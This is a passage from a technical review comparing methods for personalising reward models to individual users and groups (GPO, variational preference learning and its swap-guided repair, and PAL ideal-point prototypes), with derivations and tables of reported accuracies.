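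Zhao and colleagues use the climate question to argue that GPO does more than reproduce the views common to the whole dataset. They published the predictions for six groups, which is enough for a rough check. The last column below gives the score from predicting each group's answers with the average of the other five groups' answers. "Prompted Alpaca" is Alpaca-7B with a description of the group in its prompt.

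| Group | "Very worried": actual | GPO's prediction | Score: GPO | Score: prompted Alpaca | Score: average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 45.4% | 44.7% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Less than high school | 39.9% | 37.8% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Hindu | 65.5% | 77.1% | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Jewish | 48.0% | 26.2% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Liberal | 68.6% | 50.3% | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
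| Asian | 55.4% | 52.3% | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Mean | | | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

GPO scores much higher than the prompted model but almost the same as the average of the other groups. It captures the high level of worry among Hindus. Jewish respondents were somewhat less worried than the average of the other groups, and GPO greatly overestimates this difference. One question chosen as an illustration isn't enough to establish how GPO compares with a pooled model over 500 questions, but it shows that scores above 0.9 are possible without any information about the group.

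The US groups also overlap. A liberal woman with a degree who lives in the South belongs to four of the 22 groups, so holding out "liberal" doesn't remove her answers from the training data. GlobalOpinionQA is a cleaner test of adaptation to unseen groups because each country has different respondents.

A check that Suh and colleagues ran would help here. They fine-tuned language models on 3,229 survey questions, identifying each group in the prompt only by name. They then compared the predictions for each education level with the real answers of every other level. The error was larger the further apart the two levels were, as it would be if the model had learned real differences between the groups. The original language model did not show this pattern.

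Their method also works without answers from the new group and on OpinionQA questions absent from its training data, two conditions that GPO's experiments did not cover. With Llama-3-70B, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.094. Predicting equal shares gave 0.178, while comparing the survey's respondents with a random resample of themselves gave 0.031, roughly the best any method could do. If these distances are normalised in the same way as GPO's, they correspond to alignment scores of 0.91, 0.82 and 0.97. GPO scored between 0.92 and 0.95 with Alpaca, but it had 15 answers from each test group and had trained on the test questions. The comparison can't show which method is better, but it suggests that group names provide much of the same information as a few answers when a large model has enough survey data to learn from.

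### Predicting individuals

Members of a demographic group disagree among themselves, so Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO on individuals. They sampled 100 people from each of 15 OpinionQA surveys on different topics and took each person's answers to 30 questions. Twelve answers served as context and the other 18 as targets. They trained GPO on 40% of the people and tested it on the rest.

Each person gives one answer to each question, so the researchers counted a prediction as correct if the highest-scoring option was the one the person had chosen. GPO was more accurate than in-context fine-tuning and the prompting methods across the 15 topics. Training a separate model for each person was so slow that they tried it on only one survey, about guns, where GPO was also more accurate.

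These results are closer to everyday personalisation than those for groups, and the training set has many more examples of how people differ. But the comparison again left out the obvious pooled prediction, the answer that most people in the training set gave. The context and targets also came from the same survey, so a person's views on guns helped to predict their other views on guns. Using someone's opinions on public policy to predict how they would like an assistant to write an email would be much harder.

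### Which parts of the design matter

Zhao and colleagues ran ablations, which change or remove one component of GPO to see what it contributes. When GPO used Alpaca and trained on 80% of the groups, averaging the embeddings of all the tokens gave an alignment score of 0.946 on OpinionQA. Using only the last token's embedding lowered the score to 0.903, and combining the two gave 0.942.

They then replaced the order-independent transformer with a standard one that had position codes and a causal mask and predicted the targets one after another. Its scores were lower for all three training splits:

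| Share of groups used for training | GPO | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.798 | 0.780 |
| 60% | 0.820 | 0.782 |
| 80% | 0.799 | 0.772 |

The caption for these results inconsistently gives the dataset as both GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA. It is more likely GlobalOpinionQA, because GPO's scores are much lower here than in the other ablations, which used OpinionQA and also used Alpaca. The experiment changed the position codes, the mask and the order of prediction together, so the gain of 0.02 to 0.04 can't be attributed to any one of them. Both versions joined each answer and its score into one token, so the experiment doesn't test that choice.

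Another ablation added an embedding of a written description of the group to every token. This reduced the OpinionQA scores on the three splits from 0.920 to 0.900, from 0.926 to 0.916 and from 0.946 to 0.926. The second drop is smaller than the variation between runs, but the other two are clearer.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPO lacks the general knowledge needed to interpret descriptions of unfamiliar groups. The small number of training groups supports this explanation, since 40 per cent of 22 is only about nine, too few to learn what "Hindu" or "income below $30,000" implies about a person's opinions. The language models that Suh and colleagues fine-tuned had already learned such associations from ordinary text, which would explain why group names helped them. To give GPO similar knowledge, Zhao and colleagues propose starting its transformer from a pretrained language model, but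 they leave this for future work.

### From survey answers to pairwise choices

The experiments with groups and individuals all used English multiple-choice surveys with short answers. Zhao and colleagues did not test GPO on comparing two long responses to a request, which is the usual job of a reward model, but they explain how it could do this. For pairwise feedback, each context example would contain two responses and a label for the better one, and the transformer would learn to predict the label for new pairs. For ratings, it would predict the number a person gave to a single response. Developers could then use the predictions to pick among sampled responses or to train the policy.

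Long responses could cause a problem that short survey answers don't, because an average over several hundred tokens may preserve the topic of a response but lose the details that make one version better than another. The choice between two answers to the kettle question depends on length and style, whereas the options in an opinion survey differ mainly in meaning. Zhao and colleagues list testing beyond multiple choice as one of the main tasks for future work.

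*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence, from a separate method, that the training procedure can work with pairwise choices. The method also draws on neural processes, the family of models that Nguyen and Grover had adapted. Like GPO, it randomly splits each user's comparisons into context and targets, but it combines the examples by averaging rather than with a transformer. A small network converts each comparison into a vector, and a second network turns the average of these vectors into one summary z of the user. A reward function then scores each response given z, and the BTL formula gives the predicted choice. Averaging makes the order of the comparisons irrelevant and allows any number of them.

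Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates language-model responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They simulated two types of user, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest one, and kept only the pairs of responses the two disagreed on. A shared reward model was right 50% of the time, as expected with an evenly split population. With ten comparisons from a user, the personalised model nearly matched reward models trained separately for each type.

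This is easier than personalising for real people, because there were only two possible tastes and almost every comparison showed which one a user had. Accuracy fell when the context included pairs on which both types of user agreed. The experiment still covers some of what GPO's surveys did not, since the responses were ordinary chatbot answers and the model had to infer each user's taste from choices alone.

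## Variational preference learning: inferring a hidden user variable

GPO processes a user's context examples again for every prediction. VPL first condenses them into a vector z, then scores responses with a reward model that takes z as an extra input. A few choices rarely determine what a user wants, so VPL infers a probability distribution over z instead of a single value.

### A reward with a hidden input

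Poddar and colleagues write the reward as r(s, z), where s is a prompt together with a response and z is a latent variable that stands for whatever hidden context affects the user's choices. To compare two responses, VPL calculates both rewards with the same z and applies the BTL formula to the difference between them.

All users share one reward network, and only z differs between them. In the earlier example, where 70% of users prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones, z could be a single number. The network would score detailed answers higher when z is low and brief ones higher when z is high.

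No dataset records z, so VPL must learn both what z means and which values fit each user. The learned meaning is partly arbitrary, because flipping the sign of every user's z and adjusting the reward network to match would leave all the predictions unchanged. Poddar and colleagues suggest that z might reflect a person's lived experience or preferred style of response, but the learned z is only a set of numbers, with no label such as "likes short answers". The advantage is that VPL needs no demographic information about users.

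### What the encoder approximates

With only two types of user, Bayes' rule gives the ideal inference exactly. Minority users choose a brief answer 88.1% of the time and majority users 11.9%, so a brief choice is 7.4 times as likely to come from a minority user. Before any choices, the odds that a user belongs to the minority are 3 to 7, or 0.43. One brief choice multiplies these odds by 7.4 to give 3.2, a probability of 76%. A second multiplies them by 7.4 again and raises the probability to 96%.

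| The user's choices so far | Chance of belonging to the minority | Predicted chance that the next choice is brief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 35% |
| Brief | 76% | 70% |
| Brief, brief | 96% | 85% |
| Brief, detailed | 30% | 35% |
| Detailed | 5% | 16% |

The last column is the average of the two types' choice rates, weighted by their current probabilities. It can't rise above 88%, because even a user known to belong to the minority sometimes picks the detailed answer. The order of the choices doesn't matter, and one choice of each kind leaves the estimate unchanged.

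This calculation requires knowing how many types exist, how common each one is and how each one chooses. VPL starts without this knowledge, so it replaces the calculation with an encoder, a neural network that takes a user's context examples C and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component of z. These define a Gaussian distribution, written q(z | C). Developers train the encoder once on many users, and it can then compute a new user's distribution in a single pass.

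A Gaussian has only one peak, but it can represent uncertainty between two types of user. Suppose z is a single number, and the reward favours brief answers when z is above 0.52 and detailed answers when it is below. A standard Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, has 30% of its probability above 0.52, which matches the share of users in the minority who prefer brief answers. After the user chooses one brief answer, the encoder can move the mean to 1.23, which puts 76% of the probability above 0.52. After a second brief choice, it can move the mean to 2.26, which raises that probability to 96%.

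### The training objective

Training should make users' recorded choices as probable as possible. Since z is unknown, the probability of a choice y is an average over all the values z could take:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | z) p(z) dz

Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution of z before taking any of the user's choices into account, and p(y | z) is the BTL probability. For the two-type population, the average has just one term for each type. But in the language-model version, z has hundreds of components and passes through a neural network, so the integral can't be calculated exactly.

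Variational inference replaces the integral with something easier to compute. The first step multiplies and divides by the encoder's distribution, which turns the integral into an average over values of z that the encoder considers plausible:

log p(y) = log E over z from q(z | C) of [ p(y | z) p(z) / q(z | C) ]

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound:

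log p(y) ≥ E over z from q(z | C) of [ log p(y | z) ] − KL( q(z | C) ‖ p(z) )

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. VPL maximises its average over users, each time drawing a context C and a separate choice y from the same user.

The first term measures the fit to people's choices. It is minus the usual BTL loss, calculated with a z that the encoder has inferred. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution has moved from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, each component of z contributes

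½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, so the encoder incurs none when it has no information about a user. In the example with a single number, keeping σ at 1 and moving μ to 1.23 gives a penalty of 0.76, and moving it to 2.26 gives 2.56. The penalty discourages confident inferences about a user unless they improve the predictions. It also discourages the encoder from memorising each training user as an isolated point, which would leave the reward network unable to produce sensible scores for points in between.

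In practice, developers multiply the KL term by a weight β. A smaller β lets the encoder move further from the prior. This β is different from the one that controls how strongly policy training favours high rewards.

Training must also pass error information back through the random draw of z. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), which adapts VPL to training data held separately on each user's device, describes the standard solution. For each component of z, the program draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian and computes z = μ + σε. Because all the randomness is in ε, training can adjust μ and σ as usual.

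### The version for language models

For chatbot responses, Poddar and colleagues represent each prompt and response by one embedding from a pretrained language model. They compute the context embeddings in advance and keep them frozen. They use the last token's embedding, which worked better for them than two alternatives, including a weighted average over tokens. In GPO's tests on short survey answers, however, averaging worked better.

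A small network, the pair encoder, turns the two embeddings in each labelled pair into a single vector. A self-attention layer then combines the vectors from all the user's pairs to produce the μ and σ from which VPL draws z. Like GPO's transformer, this layer can give some examples more weight than others, whereas the model by Kobalczyk and colleagues takes a plain average. The vector z has 512 components with GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama 2 7B.

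To score a new response, VPL joins z to the response's embedding and passes both through another small network, which outputs the reward. Training also adjusts the language model that embeds the new responses, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small additional matrices, which takes far less memory than retraining the whole model.

With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues also found it essential to copy each labelled training pair four or eight times and give each copy a different context from the same user. If a pair always came with the same context, the model could memorise the combination. Changing the context while keeping the label the same encourages the encoder to extract what the user's choices have in common.

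The contexts come from a limited pool of pairs, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a fixed survey from which each new user answers a few questions. In the main tests on chatbot responses, a context contains up to eight pairs. A pool of 16 gives 12,870 sets of eight, but the encoder only has to interpret answers to those 16 questions. It could learn what each answer implies without learning to interpret choices on unfamiliar pairs, such as those a user makes in ordinary conversations. Poddar and colleagues list removing this restriction as future work.

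The settings for the language experiments also depart from the theory. The listed β is 0.0001 for the Pets dataset and 0.0 for UltraFeedback-P. A β of zero removes the KL term, leaving the BTL loss with an extra input computed from the user's context. Nothing in that loss stops σ from shrinking towards zero. The UltraFeedback-P results are therefore evidence for giving a reward model a learned summary of the user, but they provide little evidence about whether the full variational objective helps.

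### Accuracy on simulated users

Poddar and colleagues first tried VPL on an artificial problem with four groups of annotators, each with a different bell-shaped reward curve. A shared reward model learned an average of the four curves. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a range of scores without identifying the user, captured the wide variation in scores. VPL recovered the four curves separately.

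For language, they built two datasets of simulated users, because they knew of no large dataset of real people with recorded, conflicting preferences. In Pets, every response is a sentence about a bird, cat, dog or rabbit. All users like birds most and rabbits least. In the two-group design, half of the users prefer dogs to cats and the other half prefer cats to dogs. The "divergent" version contains only comparisons between dogs and cats.

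UltraFeedback-P uses the quality ratings in UltraFeedback, which Kobalczyk and colleagues also used. Each simulated user always chooses the response with the higher rating for one quality. UF-P-2 has two such users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty. UF-P-4 adds one for following instructions and one for truthfulness.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model scored the user's chosen response higher. The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs, and the Llama 2 7B figures come from one run.

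| Reward model | Pets, divergent (GPT-2) | Pets, full (GPT-2) | UF-P-2 (GPT-2) | UF-P-4 (GPT-2) | UF-P-2 (Llama 2 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared BTL | 63.27 | 94.92 | 49.84 | 53.48 | 47.17 |
| DPL | 70.62 | 95.00 | 49.57 | 52.92 | 49.51 |
| VPL | 100 | 100 | 74.75 | 61.49 | 76.41 |

The conference version of December 2024 repeats these figures unchanged from Poddar and colleagues' preprint of August 2024.

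The shared model scores near chance on UF-P-2 because of how Poddar and colleagues built the dataset. They removed every pair on which the two users agreed or either had no preference. As in the test by Kobalczyk and colleagues, this limits a shared model to about 50% accuracy, however good the underlying language model is.

This filtering makes it easy to see whether a method can personalise, but it exaggerates how much personalisation would matter in everyday use. Only about 4,000 of the original dataset's 64,000 pairs, or roughly 6%, remain in UF-P-2. If VPL and the shared model did equally well on the other 94%, a gain of 25 percentage points on the UF-P-2 pairs would raise overall accuracy by less than two points. Conversely, a shared model can score 92% on the full version of Pets by getting the five comparisons that everyone agrees on right and guessing between dogs and cats.

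As in that test, identifying the user is unusually simple in UF-P-2. A single answer is in principle enough to tell the two users apart, whereas one brief choice in the 70/30 population leaves a 24% chance of being wrong. Predicting which new response has the higher rating for honesty or helpfulness is harder.

In a separate test, Poddar and colleagues trained both reward models on the choices of one UF-P-4 user, who always preferred the more honest response. The shared BTL model reached 77.04% accuracy and VPL reached 77.16%. VPL therefore does as well as the shared model when there is only one preference to learn. The test also suggests that these reward models can reach at most about 77% for that user, even when they don't have to work out whose preferences they are predicting.

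By that standard, VPL's 74.75% on UF-P-2 is close to the limit and its 61.49% on UF-P-4 is much further away, although the comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different pairs. The other three users may be harder to predict than the honest one, but identifying the user is also harder. Poddar and colleagues removed only the pairs on which all four users agreed, so two users can still agree on a context example, which then doesn't help tell them apart. The number of examples also varies between two and eight. VPL still beats the shared model by eight points, but moving from two simulated users to four removes most of its advantage.

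Poddar and colleagues also plotted, in two dimensions, the values of z that the GPT-2 encoder produced on UltraFeedback-P. The two types of user formed separate clusters, although the encoder had never received their labels. The accuracy figures alone cannot show whether z distinguishes the two types, and a single cluster would have suggested that it did not.

### When the reward ignores z

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported one undivided cluster when they trained VPL on their own versions of UF-P-2 and UF-P-4. They call the problem posterior collapse, a term from research on variational autoencoders, the models from which VPL takes its objective. In a collapsed model, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every user, usually close to the prior, and the reward network predicts rewards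 without using z, so VPL behaves like a single reward model shared by all users.

The objective can itself encourage collapse if β is too large. In the 70/30 population, the average loss is 0.65 per choice for the best shared model and 0.37 for a model that knows every user's type. A perfectly informative z therefore saves 0.28. However, identifying every user's type has an average KL cost of at least

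0.3 × ln(1/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(1/0.7) = 0.61

With β at 1, this costs more than it saves. Identifying everybody beats ignoring z only if β is below about 0.46.

This follows from the derivation of the ELBO. At a β of 1, the ELBO can never exceed log p(y), the log probability of a choice when nothing is known about the user. The best shared model in this example already maximises the average of log p(y), so using z cannot improve the objective. Developers can change this by lowering β or by scoring many choices with each z, which spreads a single penalty over all of them.

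Too large a β doesn't explain most of Kim and Kim's results, because they used values between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. At the smallest value, even a KL divergence of 1,000 would add only 0.0003 to the loss. On UF-P-2, VPL collapsed at this value with both language models they tried, but not when β was ten times larger. Too strong a penalty would cause the opposite pattern.

Kim and Kim suspect two other causes. The first is that a set of complicated and sometimes ambiguous text comparisons is hard to compress into one vector, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward network learns to ignore it. The second is that the reward network also receives the full prompt and response, which often contain enough information to reduce the loss without z. Once the reward network ignores z, the fit term no longer trains the encoder to distinguish between users. Only the KL term then affects the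 encoder, and even with a tiny weight it can gradually push the encoder's output towards the prior. This would explain the drift Kim and Kim observed, in which the means and log variances started out informative and then moved towards zero.

They used several tests to detect collapse. One replaces the encoder's z with random noise from the prior. If the predictions hardly change, the reward network isn't using the information about the user. Another reverses every choice in a user's context, simulating a user with opposite tastes. The encoder's output stays the same if the model has collapsed, but in a working model trained on Pets, the mean changed sign while the variance stayed about the same, so the encoder inferred the opposite taste with about equal confidence.

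A third test counts active units, the components of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of β, with either Llama-3.2-3B or Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows accuracy at β = 0.000003, averaged over three training runs. The last row shows results for Kim and Kim's proposed fix.

| Reward model | Pets (3B) | Pets (8B) | UF-P-2 (3B) | UF-P-2 (8B) | UF-P-4 (3B) | UF-P-4 (8B) |
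|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared BTL | 57.48 | 60.74 | 62.25 | 62.59 | 57.07 | 57.40 |
| DPL | 62.02 | 61.03 | 62.22 | 62.74 | 57.04 | 57.66 |
| VPL | 99.67 | 75.33 | 62.37 | 62.66 | 57.03 | 57.14 |
| Swap-guided | 100 | 100 | 63.28 | 63.71 | 61.56 | 62.21 |

VPL was no better than the shared model on either UltraFeedback-P dataset. On UF-P-2, about 90% of the components of z were active at this β, so a lack of active units can't explain the result. The encoder was producing different values for different users, but the reward model gained almost nothing from them. At the smallest β, with no active units, VPL's accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower. Counting active units can therefore detect a complete collapse, but a high count does not mean that a model has learned to personalise.

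These results differ greatly from VPL's original 25-point advantage, in large part because of the datasets. If two users judge the same pairs and always disagree, no shared model can score 62%. Kim and Kim's UF-P-2 must therefore either include pairs on which the users agree or contain more choices from one user than from the other. If it includes agreed pairs, the reward network can improve its predictions by learning what everyone likes, and may never have to use z. On Poddar and colleagues' filtered pairs, the network can't improve without z, so training strongly favours keeping z informative. A dataset of real users would probably contain many agreed pairs too.

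The language models and settings also differ. Kim and Kim did not report results for a β of zero, the value Poddar and colleagues list for UltraFeedback-P. Setting β to zero would remove the KL term and its pull towards the prior, but the reward network could still ignore z, so it's unclear whether this would have prevented the failure.

### Repairing the encoder with swapped choices

Kim and Kim's method, swap-guided preference learning, turns the reversed-choice test into part of the training. For each user, the encoder also processes a copy of the context in which every choice is reversed. An additional loss compares the two outputs:

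½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and ℓ are the vectors of means and log variances for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the reversed user, and η sets the balance between the two terms. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore lowest when reversing the choices reverses the direction of the mean vector and leaves the direction of the log-variance vector unchanged. If the encoder gives both users the same nonzero mean vector, the first term takes its largest value.

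Reversing every choice is artificial. A user who prefers brief answers has a plausible opposite, but the reversed copy also prefers wrong answers wherever the real user chose the right ones. The reward network shouldn't treat such a user as realistic. Kim and Kim limit this problem by applying the extra loss only to the encoder, so the reward network can still favour correct answers for both positive and negative values of z.

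The second component, an inverse autoregressive flow, changes the shape of the distribution over z. It applies a short series of learned transformations that shift and rescale the Gaussian sample depending on the user, so the resulting distribution can have several peaks or a long tail. In Kim and Kim's version, the part of the user's information that changes sign under reversal controls the shifts, and the part that stays the same controls the scaling. This keeps evidence about the direction of a user's taste separate from background information about the pairs.

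The third component changes how z affects the reward. VPL joins z to the response's embedding, so the network can learn to give z no weight. The new version uses z to calculate a multiplier and an offset for each dimension of the embedding. This gives z a more direct influence on the whole embedding, though training can still reduce that influence when z is uninformative.

Kim and Kim tested combinations of the three components on UF-P-4 with Llama-3.1-8B. Without the flow, accuracy stayed at about 57% and no units were active, even with both of the other components. The flow alone raised accuracy to 59.1%. Adding either the conditioning or the extra loss on reversed choices, which gives the method its name, raised it to about 62.1%, and all three together reached 62.2%. The conditioning helped more in a test on the smaller model in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

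An ordinary flow, which does not separate shifts from scaling, gave smaller gains. Adding one to VPL on the same dataset and model raised accuracy from 57.1% to 58.7%. The full swap-guided method reached 60.6% with an ordinary flow and 62.2% with the specialised one. Accuracy fell slightly when Kim and Kim increased the number of transformations from two to four.

The repair adds little to training time. On UF-P-4, the 8B model took 23.9 hours of GPU time with the swap-guided method and 23.8 with VPL. The swap-guided method improves on the shared model by four to five percentage points on UF-P-4, but by only about one point on UF-P-2. Kim and Kim did not train a separate reward model for each type of user, so we can't tell whether one point is most of what personalisation could gain on UF-P-2 or whether the encoder still misses much of what distinguishes the two users.

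## PAL: placing each user between a few prototype users

PAL describes each user with far fewer numbers than VPL, which infers a vector with hundreds of components. PAL learns a small number K of prototype users from everyone's comparisons and describes each person as a blend of them, such as 25% of one prototype and 75% of another. With K set to 1, everybody has the same description and PAL becomes a shared reward model, so researchers can measure what personalisation adds by changing only K.

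### The ideal point model

PAL takes its geometry from the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. The model represents people and options as points in the same space. A person's ideal point marks what they would like best, and they prefer whichever of two options is closer to it.

In *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of his former teacher, Tversky (1992) gives the example of voters ranking candidates who differ only on a left-right line. A voter to the left of every candidate ranks them from left to right, and a voter near the middle favours the central ones. No voter can prefer both the left and the right candidate to the central one, because no point on the line is closer to both of them than to the central candidate. The model therefore allows people to disagree completely, but rules out some rankings for everyone.

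The three kettle answers fit this pattern if they lie on a line from short to long. Users who rank the page first, then the paragraph, then the sentence have an ideal point near the long end. Users who rank the paragraph first and the page last have an ideal point between the sentence and the paragraph. Someone who liked the page and the sentence but not the paragraph would not fit on the line, but a second dimension could represent that preference.

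Ideal points suit qualities such as length or formality, where people want different amounts and dislike both too much and too little. They can also represent a quality everyone wants more of, such as accuracy. If the ideal point lies far beyond any actual response, more accuracy always brings a response closer to it.

Coombs's rule is deterministic, whereas PAL predicts a probability:

P(user prefers A to B) = h(‖B − a‖² − ‖A − a‖²)

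Here a is the user's ideal point, and h is a link function that rises with its input and equals one half at zero. If h is the logistic function, this is the BTL model with the reward restricted to minus the squared distance from a.

This restriction reduces the number of comparisons needed to learn a ranking. Chen and colleagues cite earlier results showing that ranking m items takes on the order of m log m comparisons in general, but only d log m if the items lie in a known space with d dimensions. Once the model has located a user, it can also rank new responses without further comparisons.

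### Learning the space

Pretrained models provide an embedding for each response, but the distances between embeddings may not match what people care about. Two answers with the same advice about descaling a kettle may have similar embeddings even if one is ten times as long. Chen and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that responses have useful embeddings, but a strong one that ordinary distance between those embeddings reflects human judgement.

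PAL therefore learns a map f that moves the embeddings into a new space where distance predicts choices better. In the simplest case, f multiplies each embedding by a matrix L, and the squared distance becomes

‖Lx − La‖² = (x − a)ᵀ LᵀL (x − a)

The matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others. If one direction represents length, stretching it threefold makes a difference in length count nine times as much in the squared distance. In the experiments on text and images, f is a two-layer neural network, which can also bend the space. All users share the same f, so the model assumes that people agree on which responses are similar even when they disagree about which are good.

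### Fixed and prompt-dependent ideals

PAL has two variants. Both PAL papers write the personalised "reward" as a distance, so a lower value means a stronger preference. The preprint acknowledges in a footnote that it is more like a cost. Variant B keeps the same formula but replaces the distance with a measure of similarity, so, taken literally, users prefer the response that is less similar to their ideal. The slip is harmless, because training can reverse the sign of f. In the versions below, a higher reward always means a stronger preference:

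PAL-A: r(x, c, user) = −‖f(x, c) − f(a)‖², where a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

PAL-B: r(x, c, user) = f(x) · z(c), where z(c) = w₁g₁(c) + … + w_K g_K(c)

The response embedding is x and the prompt embedding is c. Each user has weights w₁ to w_K, which can't be negative and must add up to one. In PAL-A, each prototype is a fixed ideal point p. In PAL-B, each prototype is a small network g that turns the prompt into a preferred direction.

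For an example of PAL-A, suppose f leaves every point where it is and the two prototypes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal point at (0.25, 0.75). Response A is at (0, 1) and response B is at (1, 0). The squared distances are

A: 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125

B: 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125

The reward gap is 1, so with a logistic link the user chooses A 73% of the time. A compromise response at (0.25, 0.75) would have a reward of zero, the highest possible, and this user would choose it over A 53% of the time.

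Averaging the prototypes' own rewards gives the same gap. The prototype at (1, 0) has a reward of −2 for A and 0 for B, while the prototype at (0, 1) has 0 for A and −2 for B. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the averages are −0.5 and −1.5, which differ by 1. The gaps always match in PAL-B, and they match in PAL-A whenever f is linear. In these cases, PAL amounts to K reward models with shared parts, averaged using each user's weights. PAL cannot exactly represent a user whose tastes fall outside the range of the prototypes.

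PAL-B lets a user's preferences vary with the prompt. Suppose f places a detailed answer at (1, 0) and a brief one at (0, 1). For the kettle question, one prototype's direction is (1, 0) and the other's is (0, 1). The user in the example then has a reward of 0.25 for the detailed answer and 0.75 for the brief one, and chooses the brief one 62% of the time. For a question about a medical diagnosis, both prototypes might have the direction (1, 0), and the same user, with the same weights, would choose the detailed answer 73% of the time. In PAL-A, the user's ideal point stays fixed, so the prompt can affect the reward only by changing the response's position.

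PAL-B scales the outputs of f and of each g to length one, so every reward lies between −1 and 1. With an ordinary logistic link, the model can never give a choice a probability above 88%, although a steeper link would remove this limit. A user split equally between two opposite prototypes has a z of zero and appears indifferent to every response. Developers could not tell from the weights alone whether this person has moderate tastes or strong ones that neither prototype captures.

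In the conference paper, Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default. They got PAL-A to work about as well in most settings, but it may need more engineering.

### Fitting the weights and prototypes together

Nobody tells PAL which users are alike or what the prototypes should represent. Developers choose K, usually by checking which value predicts held-out comparisons best. They start with random weights, prototypes and maps, then repeat the following steps:

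1. Draw a small batch of comparisons from different users.
2. Use each user's current weights to calculate the ideal point (PAL-A) or the preferred direction for the prompt (PAL-B).
3. Calculate the rewards of both responses.
4. Compute a loss that is high when the rejected response has the higher reward.
5. Adjust f, the prototypes and the weights of the users in the batch to reduce the loss.

Every comparison helps train f and the prototypes, but only a user's own comparisons change that user's weights. PAL stores K unrestricted numbers for each user and passes them through a softmax, so the weights are positive and sum to one. In the Reddit experiments, Chen and colleagues gave these numbers a learning rate 50 times that of the two-layer networks so that users' weights could shift more easily between prototypes early in training.

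The loss can be the usual BTL loss or a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − gap), where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The hinge loss is zero once the gap reaches 1, so widening the gap further doesn't reduce it. Developers can use the hinge loss without knowing the true link function, but the resulting scores don't translate directly into probabilities.

For a new user, developers freeze f and the prototypes and fit only the weights to that user's context examples, starting from random values. Before the user has made any choices, developers can use the average of the seen users' weights. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a linear f, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows with K and not with the size of the embedding, if enough other users have supplied data.

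The preprint calls PAL interpretable, and developers can look at which responses score highest for each prototype. But the prototypes are not always unique. If every user lies well inside a triangle formed by three prototypes, a slightly larger triangle can predict the same choices once each user's weights are adjusted. A user's 70% weight on prototype 2 may therefore depend as much on where training happened to put the prototypes as on that user's preferences.

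### A separate embedding for every user

The main personalised method that Chen and colleagues compared with PAL puts no such limit on users' tastes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each user i a learned embedding

eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ

Everyone shares e₀, which Li and colleagues suggest can represent common preferences on matters such as factuality and safety. Each user also has their own offset, oᵢ. The embedding is a few artificial tokens that the language model processes along with the prompt. Developers can add a written description of the user if they have one.

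Li and colleagues train the embeddings and the language model together using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response's reward as the increase in its log probability during training, multiplied by a constant. A model trained with the personalised version, P-DPO, can therefore both score and generate responses.

A new user has no offset, so P-DPO uses e₀ alone and treats all new users alike. Developers could in principle fit an offset to a new user's choices, but the offset would contain far more numbers than PAL's K weights.

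### Tests with built-in disagreement

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on data with artificial differences between users and on judgements from real annotators. The table gives accuracy on new pairs from users seen in training. The rows use different versions of PAL, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Data | What determines the choices | One shared preference | Several prototypes |
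|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional simulation | Distance from one of three ideal points | 72.2% | 91.3% (K = 3) |
| Pick-a-Filter, mixture ratio 1 | Real choices of images, plus an added colour preference | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| Reddit summaries, relabelled | The length of the summary | 60.0% | 92.8% (K = 2) |
| Reddit summaries, original labels | Hired annotators' judgements | 59.3% | 59.7% (K = 5) |

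In the simulation, 100 artificial users each judged 100 pairs of random points and always chose the one closer to their ideal point. With one prototype, PAL placed it near the centre of the three true ideal points. This still gave 72% accuracy, because users in every group usually reject a point that is far from all three ideals. With two prototypes, accuracy rose to 84%, with one prototype matching one group's ideal point and the other lying between those of the remaining two groups. In a separate 16-dimensional simulation, where users were blends of the prototypes, using several prototypes improved accuracy by about seven percentage points.

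These simulated users chose exactly as the ideal point model assumes, so the simulations test whether training can recover that structure, not whether real people's preferences have it. The preprint also reports that adding prototypes can reduce accuracy when each seen user has supplied too few comparisons.

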